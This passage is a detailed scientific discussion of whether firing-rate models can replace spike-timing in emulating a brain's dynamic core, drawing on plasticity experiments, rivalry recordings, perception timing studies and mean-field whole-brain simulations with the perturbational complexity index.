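This is the best evidence from the three models that spike-order learning can build something a core would need. Groups in a core must exchange signals for hundreds of milliseconds, which they can't do if the network falls silent. It doesn't show that spike order was essential. Izhikevich and Edelman credit their learning rule with favouring connections that let time-locked activity reverberate, but they report no comparison with a rate-based rule, which might also have strengthened enough connections to keep the network active.

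Simulated brain scans showed functional clusters of a kind, with activity rising in some regions as it fell in others, much as it does in resting people. But these fluctuations took between 10 and 100 seconds, far too slow for a dynamic core.

Izhikevich and Edelman also ran the trained network twice from the same starting state, adding a single spike in one neuron the second time. The extra spike caused many others to appear or disappear, and within half a second the activity of the whole cortex was different. They suggest that individual spikes may be too volatile to matter, so that only statistical patterns count, or that every spike may help to shape the state of the brain. In either case, an emulation that simulates every spike would soon diverge from the original if it got even one wrong. The fair test of any emulation, whether it uses spikes or rates, is therefore whether its activity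 has the right statistics.

### When a timing rule becomes a rate rule

Many learning rules use only rates. The best known is the BCM rule, named after Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro:

dw/dt = η × x × y × (y − θ)

The sender's rate is x, the receiver's rate is y, and η sets the speed of learning. The connection weakens when the receiver fires below the threshold θ and strengthens when it fires above θ. The threshold rises when the receiver has been very active, which keeps the connection from strengthening without limit. *Multicoding in neural information transfer suggested by mathematical analysis* describes the usual biological explanation, that rapid firing lets a lot of calcium into the receiving neuron and strengthens the synapse, while slow firing lets in a modest amount and weakens it.

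A timing rule turns into a rate rule if the two neurons fire independently. Every gap between their spikes is then equally common, and the exponential rule averages out to

dw/dt = x × y × (A₊τ₊ − A₋τ₋)

With Izhikevich's numbers, and the time constants in seconds, the bracket is −0.0004. The connection between two neurons firing independently at 5 spikes per second therefore weakens by 0.01 each second. The connection in the earlier sender-first example strengthens by about 0.3 per second, thirty times as much, so spike order has the larger effect if the neurons always fire in that order. If only about 3% of the sender's spikes arrived 10 milliseconds before a receiver's spike and the rest were independent, the two effects would cancel.

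This average rule always weakens the connection, unlike the BCM rule, but the connection can also strengthen if each arriving spike is paired only with the receiver's nearest spike on either side. With this pairing, if A₊ is 0.1, A₋ is 0.05, τ₊ is 15 milliseconds and τ₋ is 40 milliseconds, independent random firing weakens the connection when the receiver fires at less than about 17 spikes per second and strengthens it above that. Other modellers have derived rate rules from more detailed descriptions of timing. *A Theoretical Framework to Derive Simple, Firing-Rate-Dependent Mathematical Models of Synaptic Plasticity* starts from a model in which spikes change a synapse through calcium, and fits a compact formula to how that change depends on firing rates.

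Rates can also be enough when they determine the order of spikes. Izhikevich describes how this could happen when a burst of inhibition silences several neurons at once. The neurons recover exponentially, so the least inhibited fires first. A neuron that receives twice as much inhibition as another fires about 7 milliseconds later if both recover with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and this gap stays the same if the inhibition of both doubles. A modeller who knew the ratio of the inputs could work out the order, and the resulting change in the connection, without simulating spikes.

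The exponential rule can also be applied to population rates if they are measured often enough. If volleys from one group regularly reach another group 10 milliseconds before it fires, rates measured every 2 milliseconds will show the order. Applying the rule to these rates changes the average connection between the groups correctly, but it doesn't determine which neurons within each group became more strongly connected.

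### Spike order at natural calcium levels and firing patterns

Most of the evidence for spike-timing-dependent plasticity comes from slices of brain tissue in fluid with much more calcium than a living brain contains. Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels*, repeated the standard experiment in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at several concentrations. A typical natural level is around 1.3 millimolar (mM). They paired single spikes 100 to 150 times at low frequency, with gaps of 5 to 25 milliseconds, and then tried pairing them faster:

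| Calcium | Pairings per second | Sender first | Receiver first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mM | 0.3 | +24% | −32% |
| 1.8 mM | 0.3 | −27% | −29% |
| 1.3 mM | 0.3 | no change | no significant change |
| 1.3 mM | 10 | +29% | −25% |

At the natural calcium level, the classic effect disappeared at low frequency but returned at 10 pairings per second, where spike order again determined whether the synapse strengthened or weakened. When the receiver fired a burst of three spikes per pairing at 1.3 mM, the synapse weakened by 39% if the receiver fired first, but it did not strengthen if the sender did. Inglebert and colleagues conclude that isolated pairs of spikes probably change nothing in a living brain. This counts against the exponential rule in Izhikevich's 2006 model, where every pairing changes the connection and neurons fire only a few times a second.

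It is weaker evidence against timing itself, because neurons sometimes fire quickly. Inglebert and colleagues cite recordings from resting rats in which about 20% of firing events in the hippocampus were bursts. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* simulated cortical connections at 1.2 mM and found that strengthening required firing at 30 spikes per second or more, and weakening required 20. Those rates are far above the cortical baseline, so if the model is right, most learning happens in brief episodes of intense activity.

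Natural firing is also irregular, whereas the standard experiments use evenly spaced pairs of spikes. In *Natural firing patterns reduce sensitivity of synaptic plasticity to spike-timing*, Graupner and Ostojic (2013) fitted models to slice experiments and found that the standard protocols exaggerate the influence of timing. In *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction in rat brain slices, on connections from the cortex to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions.

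When spike pairs were evenly spaced at one a second, order mattered, but its effect was the reverse of the usual rule. Synapses strengthened by 31% when the receiver fired about 13 milliseconds before the sender and weakened by 26% when it fired about 23 milliseconds after. Dembitskaya and colleagues then delivered the pairs at random moments, averaging three a second, a normal rate for these neurons in awake rats. Synapses strengthened by 30 to 45% whichever neuron fired first, at every gap tested from 142 milliseconds with the receiver first to 161 milliseconds with the sender first.

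A rule that used only the average rate over the whole session would also fail, because evenly spaced pairs at the same average rate produced no significant change at most of the same gaps. The difference came mainly from bursts. When Dembitskaya and colleagues kept only the pairs that fell within 150 milliseconds of another pair, about 60% of the total, the synapses strengthened as much as with the full set. A rate measured over 50 or 100 milliseconds would register such bursts without recording the order of individual spikes.

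Neither slice experiment tested the connections most relevant to a core, which are those within the cortex and between the cortex and thalamus. Dembitskaya and colleagues also used 2 mM calcium. They caution that a wider time window doesn't mean a purely rate-based process has replaced spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and they cite a 2025 study that found signs of such plasticity in the motor cortex of mice learning to press a lever. By contrast, the review *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* describes synapses in the hippocampus that learn from events seconds apart. The brain probably uses more than one learning rule, so an emulator may need different rules for different pathways.

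### Running for a second and learning for years

Long-term learning hardly matters for an emulation that runs for one second. Even under Izhikevich's rule, five pairings change a connection by less than 4% of its maximum strength, so an emulator could copy the strengths from the original brain and hold them fixed. The model would still need to include the way synapses weaken or strengthen for a few hundred milliseconds after a run of spikes, but this depends on how much the sending neuron has recently fired, not on which neuron fired first. The only remaining question is the one raised by the jitter experiment, whether millisecond timing matters during that second.

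Small errors in learning add up over time. If a modeller took the sender-first pair from the earlier example, discarded the order and kept the average rule, the connection's strength would fall by 0.01 per second and reach zero in ten minutes. In the original network, it would have risen to its maximum in 13 seconds. A rate rule fitted to the brain's behaviour would do better, but only if the relationship between rates and spike order didn't change while the emulation learned new things.

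A core might survive many such errors. *Spontaneous emergence and evolution of neuronal sequences in recurrent networks*, by Shao, Riquelme and Gjorgjieva, reports simulations in which individual connections kept changing while the overall distribution of strengths stayed stable. If a core needs only suitable average connections between groups, a rule based on fast population rates could maintain it for years, even if the rule strengthened the wrong synapses within each group. The emulated person might remain conscious but remember different things from the original, because new memories may depend on exactly which synapses changed.

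Long runs also give the strongest reason to use firing rates, because simulating a year of learning at the speed of the human-scale spiking simulation would take at least 65 years.

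## Binocular rivalry recordings and the time a percept takes to form

Edelman and Tononi also looked for signs of the core in people. If a core underlies experience, the brain's response to a picture should change when the person stops seeing it, even if the picture stays in front of their eyes. Binocular rivalry, which Lumer simulated, makes this comparison possible. When the two eyes view pictures that can't merge, people see one for a few seconds, then the other. As Blake and Logothetis (2002) describe, the switches are unpredictable, and strengthening one picture mainly shortens the periods when it is invisible, with little effect on how long it stays visible each time.

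### Tagging each eye's picture with a flicker

During rivalry, the brain receives both pictures at once, so experimenters need a way to separate its responses to them. In frequency tagging, each picture flickers at its own frequency, and brain activity at that frequency marks the response to that picture.

Tononi, Srinivasan, Russell and Edelman used this method in *Investigating neural correlates of conscious perception by frequency-tagged neuromagnetic responses* (1998) and extended it in *Increased synchronization of neuromagnetic responses during conscious perception* (1999). Volunteers viewed a red vertical grating with one eye and a blue horizontal grating with the other, and reported which one they were seeing. The gratings flickered at different frequencies, between about 7 and 12 times a second. The researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which sensors around the head record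 the weak magnetic fields that electric currents in the brain produce.

The power at a grating's frequency was typically 30 to 60% higher when the person saw that grating. The increases appeared at sensors over the back, sides and front of the head. Some power at that frequency remained when the grating became invisible, so the brain was still responding to it.

Power is the square of a rhythm's size, so these increases correspond to a rhythm 14 to 26% larger. The neurons might have responded more strongly to each flicker, more of them might have responded, or the same responses might have come closer together in time. In a rhythm of 10 cycles a second, power would rise by 45% if the standard deviation of the neurons' timing fell from 20 to 17.5 milliseconds. So even if closer timing explains the whole increase, the neurons need not have been synchronized to the millisecond.

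The 1999 study, which used 148 sensors, also measured coherence between distant pairs of them. Coherence shows how consistently two signals keep the same relation at a given frequency. If X and Y describe the size and phase of the two signals in each stretch of the recording, it is

coherence = |⟨X × Y*⟩| / √(⟨|X|²⟩ × ⟨|Y|²⟩)

The angle brackets mean an average over stretches, and the asterisk reverses the sign of Y's phase, so the phase of the product is the phase difference between the two signals. Coherence is 1 if one signal always leads the other by the same fraction of a cycle and their sizes stay in proportion. It is near 0 if the phase difference varies at random. When people saw a grating, coherence at its frequency rose both within and between the hemispheres. Edelman and Tononi had predicted something like this, because they expected a picture that enters consciousness to join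 a process that links distant groups of neurons.

### The timing that a slow flicker can reveal

A flicker of 7 cycles a second has a period of 143 milliseconds, and one of 12 cycles a second has a period of 83. Two signals at such frequencies can be quite coherent while the delay between them varies by many milliseconds. The table gives the standard deviation of that delay for signals of constant size, assuming that it follows a bell curve:

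| Coherence | Variation in delay at 10 cycles per second | Variation in delay at 40 cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 ms | 1.8 ms |
| 0.6 | 16 ms | 4 ms |
| 0.3 | 25 ms | 6 ms |

The timing of individual spikes can be even looser, because each MEG sensor adds up the fields of a great many neurons. Suppose two regions each have 10,000 neurons firing 4 spikes per second on average. In both regions, the chance of firing rises and falls by half, 10 times a second, and each neuron otherwise fires independently. A typical neuron would skip more than half of the cycles, but the two regions' total activity would still have a coherence above 0.99 in one-second stretches.

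Spike jitter would also be hard to detect this way. Shifting every spike by up to 4 milliseconds in either direction would weaken a 10-per-second rhythm by about 1%, and shifts of up to 10 milliseconds would weaken it by about 6%. In Lumer, Edelman and Tononi's 1997 simulation, disturbances of about 4 milliseconds changed how strongly neurons fired. These recordings could not show whether the human brain is equally sensitive.

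The recordings do count against a very slow rate model. Averaging over 100 milliseconds removes a 10-per-second rhythm completely, but averaging over 20 milliseconds keeps 94% of it. A model that passed on each group's population rate every 20 milliseconds could therefore reproduce the tagged power and coherence if its groups were suitably connected.

The method is also poorly suited to measuring how quickly a cluster forms. An analysis needs at least half a second of recording to separate a tag of 8 cycles a second from one of 10, and half a second is the upper end of Edelman's range for how long integration takes.

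### Common sources, the flicker itself and attention

Two regions can show high coherence without exchanging signals, because magnetic fields spread. The field from a strong source at the back of the head can reach sensors far apart and make their signals coherent. In later rivalry recordings, the tag appeared over the entire scalp, but its phase pattern pointed to a limited set of sources in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain. The earlier reports of coherence between distant areas may therefore partly reflect different sensors picking up the same sources.

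Source imaging reduces this problem by estimating where in the brain the fields come from. *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network* (Bock, Fesi and colleagues, 2019) applied it to ten people whose percepts lasted 1.2 to 4 seconds on average. Tagged responses in the primary visual cortex (V1), and in lower areas on the side of the brain that handle more complex shapes, followed the dominant picture. This supports the finding that power changes with perception in several areas, but it doesn't show that those areas bind together into a core.

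Even if the sources were perfectly separated, the flicker could synchronise two unconnected areas because both respond to it. Srinivasan addressed this in *Internal and external neural synchronization during conscious perception* (2004) and found that the coherence reflects both locking to the stimulus and synchrony within the brain.

Suppose half of each region's power at the tag frequency is a response that repeats exactly with the flicker, and the other half fluctuates. If the fluctuations in the two regions are unrelated, coherence is still 0.5, entirely because of the flicker, and subtracting the repeating response reduces it to zero. If the regions share their fluctuations, coherence stays high after the subtraction. Only this remaining coherence is evidence for reentry, though a third area driving both regions could also produce it.

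A faster flicker would not solve the problem. Visual cortex can follow a flicker of up to 80 cycles a second, but experiments have found no sign that the cortex's own fast rhythms synchronize with it. Locking to such a flicker would show that visual areas can follow precisely timed input, but not that they use precise timing among themselves.

The link between tagged power and consciousness is also less secure than it looked in the 1990s. In *The SSVEP tracks attention, not consciousness, during perceptual filling-in*, Davidson, Mithen and colleagues (2020) used an illusion in which objects away from the centre of view fade into their background. Paying attention to these objects makes them disappear more often, whereas in rivalry attention and visibility usually go together.

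Sixteen people watched four targets whose texture changed 15 times a second, on a background that changed 20 times a second. The response to the targets grew when people reported that the targets had disappeared. This response was higher from about 0.7 seconds before the report to 1.5 seconds after it than in the same period around a reappearance. The response fell when the experimenters actually removed the targets. The illusory disappearances came with a drop in alpha rhythms (8 to 12 cycles a second), a common sign of attention, and people with a larger drop tended to have a stronger response to the targets. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the strength of a tag mostly measures attention. Their experiment measured strength but not coherence between regions, so it weakens the 30 to 60% result more than the coherence result.

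Researchers can still use tagging to follow what someone sees. In *Tracking rivalry with neural rhythms*, Laukkonen, Lewis-Healey and colleagues (2024) combined tagged signals from many electrodes to track percepts during rivalry. But a tag, like the blood oxygen in Brette's example, can follow what a person sees without helping to cause it.

### Firing rates and faster rhythms during rivalry

The experiment has also been done with brain scanners, which measure a blood-oxygen signal that changes over seconds. In *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception*, Polonsky, Blake and colleagues gave one grating a higher contrast than the other. Higher contrast produces a stronger signal in V1, so contrast served as the tag. The signal rose and fell strongly as people's perception switched between the gratings, so a slow measure of activity was enough to follow the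 percept.

Recordings from single neurons are harder to reconcile with an account based on firing rates alone. Polonsky and colleagues discuss experiments on cats in which synchrony among V1 neurons followed the percept but mean firing rates did not. This is the most direct evidence from rivalry that spike timing can carry information that firing rates omit. However, the experimenters had induced a squint in the cats, which changes how signals from the two eyes combine, so the result may not hold in animals with normal sight.

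Further along the visual pathway, firing rates track the percept much more closely. In *The role of temporal cortical areas in perceptual organization*, Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997) recorded from monkeys trained to report what they saw. About 90% of the neurons studied in the temporal cortex changed their firing with the percept. If the core includes these areas but not V1, as some theorists suspect, its firing rates might follow experience closely even if those in V1 do not.

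In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, Doesburg, Green and colleagues looked for faster coordination without relying on a flicker. They found that switches in rivalry coincided with bursts of synchrony in the gamma band, which includes rhythms of around 40 cycles a second. The bursts recurred at a theta rate, roughly 4 to 7 times a second. They propose that each burst forms one moment of perception, and that the synchronized assembly then dissolves and forms again.

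This would fit the dynamic core, because a theta cycle lasts about 140 to 250 milliseconds, long enough for six to ten gamma cycles of 25 milliseconds each. A core could therefore take hundreds of milliseconds to form and still depend on much finer coordination. But scalp recordings also mix signals from different sources, and not every test finds such synchrony. When people watched a moving pattern that they could see as one object or as separate parts, gamma synchrony between the hemispheres was the same for both percepts, while slower beta rhythms were stronger when the parts looked joined.

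In a more recent study of rivalry, Mokri and Mendola (2025) found that alpha power fell before a switch, which they interpret as weakening inhibition that destabilises the current percept. Signals ran from parietal to visual areas before a picture became dominant, and from visual to parietal areas after the switch. Both directions therefore matter, as Edelman would expect, but his definition of reentry requires two populations to stimulate each other at the same time, and a sequence of one-way influences doesn't establish that. Alpha cycles last 77 to 125 milliseconds, so population firing rates over short intervals could carry this exchange too.

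### Where "hundreds of milliseconds" comes from

The dynamic core's time limit comes from experiments on how long perception and decisions take. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, quote Tononi's 2004 estimate that a sensory experience takes up to 100 to 200 milliseconds to form fully, and that a single conscious moment lasts no more than 2 to 3 seconds.

Such estimates come partly from the psychological refractory period, in which people respond late to the second of two tasks that follow each other closely. If choosing a response to the first stimulus occupies some central process for 300 milliseconds, and the second stimulus is ready for that process 100 milliseconds after the first, the second waits 200 milliseconds. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) treat the second stimulus as nonconscious during this delay. They also describe the attentional blink, in which people miss a brief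 stimulus because it comes within a few hundred milliseconds of another that occupies them.

The refractory period is indirect evidence about percepts. The delay may reflect the time it takes to choose a response, even if the person sees the second stimulus at once. Masking tests perception more directly. A target appears briefly, a second pattern (the mask) follows in the same place, and the person reports whether they saw the target. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) reported in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* that people miss the target unless the mask comes at least about 50 milliseconds later. In some models, this threshold arises because recurrent circuits, in which signals return to their source, need time to establish sustained activity.

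The 50-millisecond interval measures the target's head start over the mask, which also has to travel through the visual system, and not the time the percept takes to form. The brain's response lasts much longer. *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* summarises Del Cul's recordings as two phases. Before 300 milliseconds, activity spreads from the back of the brain towards parietal and temporal areas. After 300 milliseconds, a large response appears in the prefrontal cortex and the earlier areas become active again, with a peak around 370 milliseconds for the most visible targets.

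A person can also process a stimulus without seeing it. A word shown for 29 milliseconds between masks can remain invisible but still speed up the response to the same word a moment later. So the long interval can't be due only to the time signals take to reach the areas that recognise words.

In other experiments, a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. When a light flashes beside a moving object, the object usually appears ahead of the flash. In *Motion Integration and Postdiction in Visual Awareness*, Eagleman and Sejnowski (2000) varied what the object did after the flash and found that its perceived position depended on its movement over roughly the next 80 milliseconds. In *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013) showed people a faint striped patch and then drew their attention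 to its location. This made them more likely to see the patch, even when the cue came 400 milliseconds after it.

Philosophers disagree about what such effects measure. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the Observer*, point out that the brain might wait for the later event before producing an experience, or might produce one experience and then overwrite the memory of it. The person would give the same report either way. If the brain overwrites the memory, the 400 milliseconds are better evidence about memory than about how long a percept takes to form.

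The measured intervals cover a wide range:

| Measurement | Interval |
|---|---|
| Gap between target and mask needed to see the target | about 50 ms |
| Later movement that affects an object's apparent position at the flash | about 80 ms |
| Tononi's estimate for a fully formed sensory experience | up to 100–200 ms |
| Extra activity for seen emotional faces | about 180 ms after the face |
| Peak of the late response to a clearly visible masked target | about 370 ms after the target |
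| Extra activity for seen visuospatial stimuli | about 400 ms after the stimulus |
| Longest delay at which a cue helped people see a faint patch | 400 ms |

The two entries on extra activity come from *Cortical Neural Synchronization Underlies Primary Visual Consciousness of Qualia*, which compares trials in which people saw a stimulus with trials in which they missed it. The main peaks in the brain's response came at the same times in both, but some areas were more active when people saw the stimulus. In touch, the difference between felt and missed stimuli can begin even earlier, 30 to 70 milliseconds after a faint touch, but this doesn't mean that the percept is complete by then.

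Kent and Wittmann object that brief stimuli give a misleading picture of experience. They argue that conscious time flows over seconds, as when someone hears "Hey Jude" as one phrase although its words arrive separately. They think the brain assembles this longer experience from nonconscious units that each last a few hundred milliseconds. If so, the core's time limit may describe those units better than it describes experience.

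### Duration and precision

None of these intervals measures how precisely the parts of a percept must be timed. Suppose a signal takes 25 milliseconds to travel round a reentrant loop, and a percept needs eight trips, or 200 milliseconds. The groups in the loop might respond only if a volley arrives within 4 milliseconds of the expected moment. Or they might add up their input over 20 milliseconds, so that a volley arriving 10 milliseconds late works as well as one arriving on time. The percept takes 200 milliseconds in both cases, but jitter of 10 milliseconds would stop it from forming only in the first.

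Masking gives some indication of how precise a model's timing must be. Near the threshold, moving a mask from 40 to 60 milliseconds after the target can make the target visible. A model that updated its firing rates in steps of 100 milliseconds would put the target and mask in the same step, losing their order, 60% of the time at the shorter gap and 40% of the time at the longer one. Steps of 10 milliseconds would preserve the gap well enough, and the experiment doesn't require finer ones.

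Fast synchrony could still be the mechanism that forms a percept within those intervals. *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* describes recordings in which distant sites synchronised at about 40 cycles a second some 200 milliseconds after people saw a high-contrast face. The effect disappeared when the face was upside down and people did not recognise it. A second period of synchrony accompanied the motor response, and timing was scattered between the two periods. The first period coincided with recognition, but nobody disrupted the synchrony to test whether recognition would fail.

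### Synchrony in the 2025 adversarial test

A much larger experiment later tested synchrony as a prediction of Tononi's integrated information theory. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate Consortium compared that theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a network including the prefrontal cortex makes it available across the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and other researchers ran the tests.

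The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded brain activity with fMRI in 120 of them, with MEG in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients who already had them for epilepsy treatment. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised with areas specialised for faces or objects for as long as the stimulus was visible. Workspace theorists predicted a brief link between specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

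The consortium did not find the sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, but it found synchronisation between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were looking at. It judged the missing synchrony a serious challenge to the claim that connectivity within the back of the cortex specifies what a person experiences.

The dynamic core hypothesis makes a different prediction because it allows the core's membership to keep changing. While a face stays visible for 1.5 seconds, the neurons representing it could take part in a series of short-lived cores without any two areas staying in phase throughout. The hypothesis also doesn't confine the core to the back of the cortex, so it is compatible with links to frontal areas.

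The experiment also used only easily visible stimuli, so it had no unseen ones for comparison and couldn't test whether synchrony appears only with consciousness, as the rivalry studies had tried to do. Studies that stimulate the cortex of sleepers and patients do compare conscious with unconscious states, but they measure the complexity of the response, not synchrony.

The missing synchrony is mildly encouraging for an emulation. If people can keep seeing a face while early and specialised visual areas are out of phase, an emulation may not have to synchronise those areas to sustain the percept. But electrodes inside the skull cover only a few places in each patient and mostly record the summed activity of many neurons. They could have missed brief synchrony while the percept forms, or precise timing among a small share of the neurons.

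## Whole-brain models built from population rates

If visual areas don't have to stay in phase to sustain a percept, perhaps they need only exchange firing rates. Recordings can't settle this, because nobody can remove the spikes from a living brain and keep the rates, but a computer model can simulate rates without spikes. Since 2023, several teams have simulated the human brain as a network of regions described by population rates, and tested their models with a measure that distinguishes conscious from unconscious people. These models are the closest existing systems to a rate-coded emulation, although they have at most about a thousand units and don't reproduce any person's memories.

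### How a mean-field model works

A mean-field model replaces a large population of neurons with equations for a few averages. Bossard and colleagues explain how to derive one family of these models, which Alain Destexhe and co-workers developed. The derivation divides time into bins of length T and follows each population's rate from one bin to the next.

The derivation assumes that each neuron fires at most once per bin, independently of the others, with a probability that depends only on the current rates. On average, this gives

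T dν/dt = F(ν) − ν

Here ν is the population rate, and F, the transfer function, is the rate at which a typical neuron would eventually fire if its inputs stayed constant. The equation has the same form as the Wilson–Cowan equation, but the modellers fit F to simulations of spiking neurons instead of choosing a convenient curve. They calculate how the incoming rates affect a neuron's average voltage and the size and speed of its voltage fluctuations, and then how often the voltage crosses the firing threshold.

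F therefore includes the effect of random fluctuations, but only for inputs that are nearly independent. Synchronous inputs are not independent, and they can change a neuron's output even when the inputs' rates stay the same, as in Salinas and Sejnowski's simulations.

A fuller version of the model also has equations for the variances of the rates and for how the rates of different populations vary together. If the neurons fire independently, the variance of the rate in the next bin is

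F × (1/T − F) / N

With F at 5 spikes per second and bins of 5 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the rate is about 0.3 spikes per second for 10,000 neurons and about 1 for 1,000. Chance alone would therefore typically move the rate by a fifth in a neuronal group of the size Edelman and Tononi have in mind. The whole-brain versions leave out the variance equations and add external noise, which doesn't depend on a population's own activity in the same way.

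Modellers choose T, since no measurement fixes it. It has to be long enough for correlations between neurons to fade and short enough to follow changes in the rates. Modellers have used 5 milliseconds for the visual cortex's response to a stimulus, 20 as a default, and 50 to reproduce the length of the active periods in sleep-like activity. Because a neuron can fire only once per bin of length T, a T of 50 milliseconds caps the rate at 20 spikes per second, which inhibitory neurons sometimes exceed. T is also separate from the computer's time step, so a simulation that updates every 0.1 milliseconds still responds slowly if T is 50.

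### Are population rates fast enough?

A single neuron fires too rarely to signal a quick change in its rate, but 1,000 neurons that each fire 10 times a second together produce about 10 spikes every millisecond. If their rate doubles, they produce about 20. If the neurons fire independently, the original count typically varies by only about 3, so a doubling stands out within a millisecond or two.

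The rate can also change this quickly, as Gerstner's theory of spiking populations shows. Neurons that fire asynchronously are at different stages between one spike and the next, so some are always about to fire. If the voltages of 1,000 neurons are spread evenly over the 15 millivolts below threshold, an input that raises every voltage by half a millivolt makes about 33 neurons fire at once, three times as many as usually fire in a millisecond. A population can therefore respond quickly even if its neurons were not already synchronized.

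The mean-field equation responds more slowly than the population it describes. After a sudden change in F, the rate completes 63% of its change in time T and 95% in three times T, which is 15 milliseconds if T is 5 milliseconds and 150 if T is 50. If F oscillates 40 times a second, the rate varies 62% as much as F when T is 5 milliseconds, 20% as much when T is 20, and 8% as much when T is 50.

Two areas that exchange signals also have to wait for them to travel. Each leg of an exchange takes the conduction delay between the areas, about 1 millisecond to cross the synapse, and the time the receiving population needs to respond. The table gives the number of complete round trips that fit into 200 milliseconds, for three delays within the range that Izhikevich cites:

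| Response time of each population | Conduction delay of 5 ms | Conduction delay of 20 ms | Conduction delay of 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 ms | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 ms | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Population rates are not inherently too slow for a dynamic core. Conduction delays affect spikes and rates equally, so a rate model is slower only because of its response time. This adds little delay when T is 5 milliseconds, but when T is 50, even neighbouring areas complete only one exchange. The count is rough because reentrant signals flow both ways continuously and a population starts responding before its response is complete. Edelman and Tononi also don't specify how many exchanges a core needs.

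### The perturbational complexity index

The exchanges also have to produce activity that is both integrated and differentiated. In 2013, Casali and colleagues introduced a test of this, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) describes the procedure. A magnetic coil outside the head stimulates one part of the cortex with a brief pulse while scalp electrodes record the response. Researchers repeat this more than 150 times, average the first 300 milliseconds of the response across repetitions, and estimate where in the cortex the signals came from. They make a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 where the response clearly exceeds the activity before the pulse and 0 elsewhere.

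The index measures how poorly this table compresses. The Lempel–Ziv method breaks the digits into a list of different patterns. In one common version, 1,000 zeros give 44 patterns, and the most varied string of 1,000 digits gives 177. Researchers adjust the result for the proportion of 1s, since a table that is nearly all zeros would compress well however its digits were arranged.

A high index requires a response that is both widespread and varied. If the response stays near the coil, most rows contain only zeros. If it spreads everywhere but every area does the same thing, the rows are copies of one another. The table compresses well in both cases, so the index is low. Random activity doesn't raise the index much, because it largely cancels out in the average.

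The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) summarises the results in people. In conscious volunteers, the response to stimulation spreads over large regions of the cortex and differs between electrodes. In deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in some patients with brain injuries, it stays near the stimulated site and is similar across electrodes.

The index appears to follow experience rather than responsiveness. *Consciousness and complexity* reports that brain complexity stays high in REM sleep, when people often dream, and under the anaesthetic ketamine. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, used earlier recordings from 15 volunteers, five for each of three anaesthetics. Those given xenon or propofol remembered no experiences afterwards and had a lower index than when awake. Those given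 ketamine were also unresponsive but reported dreams, and their index stayed above 0.31, the threshold researchers use for consciousness.

The 300-millisecond period fits the dynamic core's time limit, but the averaging removes most activity whose timing varies from pulse to pulse. If a 40-per-second rhythm had a random phase after each of 150 pulses, averaging would reduce it to about 8% of its original size. The rhythm would then barely affect the index, even if the brain depended on it to form a core.

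### Waking and sleeping simulations

In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) applied the index to a mean-field model with 68 cortical regions. Each region has an excitatory and an inhibitory population. The strengths and lengths of the connections between regions come from scans of human nerve fibres, and the lengths determine the delays.

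The modellers switched the model between waking and sleep by changing adaptation, a current that makes a neuron less excitable after it fires. Brain chemicals such as acetylcholine reduce adaptation when people are awake. With no adaptation, the rates in the model fluctuated irregularly, with most power near 10 cycles per second, as in a relaxed waking person. Strong adaptation (60 picoamperes) gradually silenced active neurons, which then recovered and became active again, producing slow waves like those of deep sleep.

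Goldman and colleagues then raised the input to the right premotor cortex for 50 milliseconds and repeated the simulation 40 times. The disturbance reached many regions in the waking state but stayed more local and faded sooner in the sleep-like state. The index was generally higher when adaptation was low, and it dropped sharply between 40 and 60 picoamperes.

The two kinds of spontaneous activity appeared at every value of T the team tried, from 5 to 40 milliseconds. This suggests that an emulation wouldn't need one finely chosen response time to produce waking-like activity. Goldman and colleagues did not report a similar scan for the index.

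Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, extended the model to anaesthesia. Propofol prolongs the effect of inhibitory signals, while ketamine and xenon shorten the effect of excitatory ones by blocking a type of receptor called NMDA. The team represented these effects by changing how quickly synaptic signals decay, and ran 60 simulations of each state:

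| Simulated state | Adaptation | Decay of inhibition | Decay of excitation | Index in the model | Index in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefulness | 5 pA | 5 ms | 5 ms | high | high |
| Deep (non-REM) sleep | 120 pA | 5 ms | 5 ms | low | low |
| Propofol-like anaesthesia | 30 pA | 7 ms | 5 ms | low | low |
| NMDA block | 30 pA | 5 ms | 3.75 ms | low | low for xenon, high for ketamine |

Three of the four rows match. The fourth matches for xenon, which Sacha and colleagues include in their comparison with human data, but not for ketamine. Elsewhere in the study, though, the same settings represent ketamine and correctly reproduce its effect on the relation between brain activity and anatomical connections. The drug settings increase adaptation as well as changing synaptic decay, so, as Bossard and colleagues point out, the lower index can't be attributed to the synaptic change alone.

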